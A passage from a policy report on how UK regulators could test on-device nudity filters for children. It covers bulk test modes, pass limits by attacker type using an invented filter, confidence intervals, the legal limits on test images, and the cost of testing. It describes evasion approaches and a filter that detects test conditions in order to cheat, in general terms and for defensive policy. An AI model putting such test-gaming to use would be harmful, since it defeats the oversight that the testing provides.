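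Testers can't point a camera at a screen 20,000 times, so makers would have to help with access, which they could do by providing a test mode that accepts pictures in bulk. The laboratory would then run a few hundred of the same pictures through the phone's real camera and apps. If the filter's verdicts differed from those in test mode, the bulk results wouldn't count.

A right to repeat the test matters because a filter that passed may fail after its next update. Cyacomb, which makes detection software, asked Ofcom which changes would take a product outside its accreditation, and Ofcom put off deciding how to treat updates until it sets up the scheme. For phone filters, the regulator could rerun the automatic part of the test after every update, without warning the maker, and run the slower adaptive attacks only for major versions or once a year.

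Between tests, the regulator depends on incident reports. Makers get no signal when a private filter fails, so they may first learn of a new evasion method from a school, a charity or the police. A law could require makers to tell the regulator within a few days of confirming that a ready-made evasion tool works, or that a simple edit that evades the filter has begun to spread. The report would list the affected versions and an estimate of how many phones run them, but wouldn't need to include anybody's pictures.

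Finally, the regulator needs different limits for different attackers. The following limits are illustrations, applied to the invented filter from the worked example.

| Situation | Possible limit | Invented filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures, unaltered | Misses at most 5% | 4% | Pass |
| A child using simple edits | Misses at most 15% | 23.2% | Fail |
| Someone with 1,000 tries per picture | No limit yet, but the maker must publish the rate | 52% | Published |
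| A toolmaker with a copy of the model | No limit yet, but the maker must publish the rate and report any tool in circulation | 99% | Published |
| Harmless pictures | Blocks at most 1.5% | 1% | Pass |

It is too early to set a limit on how often white-box attacks may succeed, because filters without special defences almost always fail against them. A limit that nobody could meet would repeat the mistake of requiring "impossible". A limit on how often simple edits may succeed is more realistic and covers the people most likely to try to evade the filter. All five results must come from the same version of the filter at the same threshold.

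The regulator also needs a rule to account for chance. If the limit is 5% and a filter misses 48 of 1,000 pictures, its measured miss rate is 4.8%, but its true rate could easily be 6%. The regulator could require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below the limit. The filter would then pass with no more than 36 misses in a test of 1,000 pictures, or about 457 in a test of 10,000. A filter whose true rate is below the limit is more likely to pass a larger test, so its maker has a reason to want one.

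### Which pictures testers may hold

In the UK it is a crime to make or possess an indecent photograph of anyone under 18, with narrow exceptions. "Making" includes downloading or copying. The law also covers computer-generated images that look like photographs, so a laboratory can't avoid the restriction by generating pictures of children who don't exist. Tests therefore use lawful explicit pictures of adults, and they measure wrongful blocks with ordinary pictures of children, such as family beach photos.

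Testing on these adult substitutes leaves a gap in the evidence, because the law is meant above all to stop children from taking and sending nude pictures of themselves. A classifier trained mainly on adult pornography might do worse on a teenager's mirror selfie, and nobody can find out whether it does from adult pictures alone.

One way to close the gap is to run the model at an organisation that is allowed to handle abuse images for its work, as SafeToNet did with the Internet Watch Foundation. A regulator could arrange evasion tests this way, with software at the charity applying the edits, counting the verdicts and deleting the altered copies. Because each altered copy is a new illegal image, the testers would need explicit permission to create it. They would also have to consider the victims, whose pictures would be used again, and the staff who check whether the content is still recognisable.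 A small test to see whether results from images of adults also hold for abuse images would be easier to justify than a large one.

The National Crime Agency wanted Ofcom's tests to work on real images and on partly or wholly synthetic ones, and asked who would legally supply, check and store a collection of such images. The same questions would apply to a phone filter. Ofcom's draft allows for developers who never had access to the data. It leaves certain questions about bias, data processing or human checks out of the score if a developer has a valid reason for being unable to answer them. This is fair to the developer but leaves a gap in knowledge, so a public disclosure should list the unanswered questions.

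In November 2025 the UK government also announced a change in the law to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, including the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether AI models can produce child abuse images. The scheme as announced was for checking image generators, which is a different task from checking whether a filter recognises abuse images. The planned device law could specify who may test filters this way, where and under what supervision.

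### Gaming the test, and what it costs

Makers can tune their filters to any fixed test. If the regulator always used the same ten edits, a maker could train its filter on those ten and leave it weak against an eleventh. Keeping the pictures secret helps, but repeated testing gradually reveals what is in the set. Even a maker that learns nothing about the set can get a better result by testing many versions. Suppose 20 versions of a filter all have a true miss rate of 10% but tend to miss different pictures. On a 300-picture test, the best of them would typically miss about 7%, by luck alone.

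A regulator can limit the number of official test attempts, replace part of the test set each year and publish every result. It can also keep some types of edit secret from filter makers. If a filter misses 5% of pictures altered with familiar edits but 30% of those altered with the secret ones, its maker has probably trained it for the test.

A filter could also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, cutting their emissions only when the software detected test conditions. Similarly, a phone could switch to a stricter threshold when it suddenly receives thousands of explicit pictures. Testers would make such cheating harder by buying phones anonymously, spreading some of the checks over several days and mixing in many harmless pictures. The law could also treat such cheating as a serious offence.

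Fixed tests are useful despite these weaknesses, because they can show that a filter fails against simple, known evasion methods and let the regulator compare the filter with its previous version.

Cost is the better objection. Apple and Google can afford any test a regulator is likely to demand, but a small company might not be able to, so the rule could drive out their smaller competitors. That would matter because one of these, SafeToNet, has so far published more about its filter's errors than either Apple or Google.

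Regulators can spread much of the expense of testing across filters. If a regulator applies ten fixed edits to each of 2,000 explicit pictures, and reviewers spend five seconds checking that each result is still recognisable, the 20,000 checks take about 28 hours. The regulator can then use the approved pictures to test every maker's filter. At 20 pictures a second, running them through one phone takes less than 17 minutes. Adaptive and white-box tests cost more because skilled people have to attack each filter separately and review the new results.

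The regulator could run the fixed test free for every maker and base the fee for adaptive testing on the number of phones that carry the filter. A small maker might have an adaptive test every two years instead of every year, with the date of the last one shown in its public record. Exempting small makers entirely would be harder to defend, because children who use their phones need a working filter as much as other children do.
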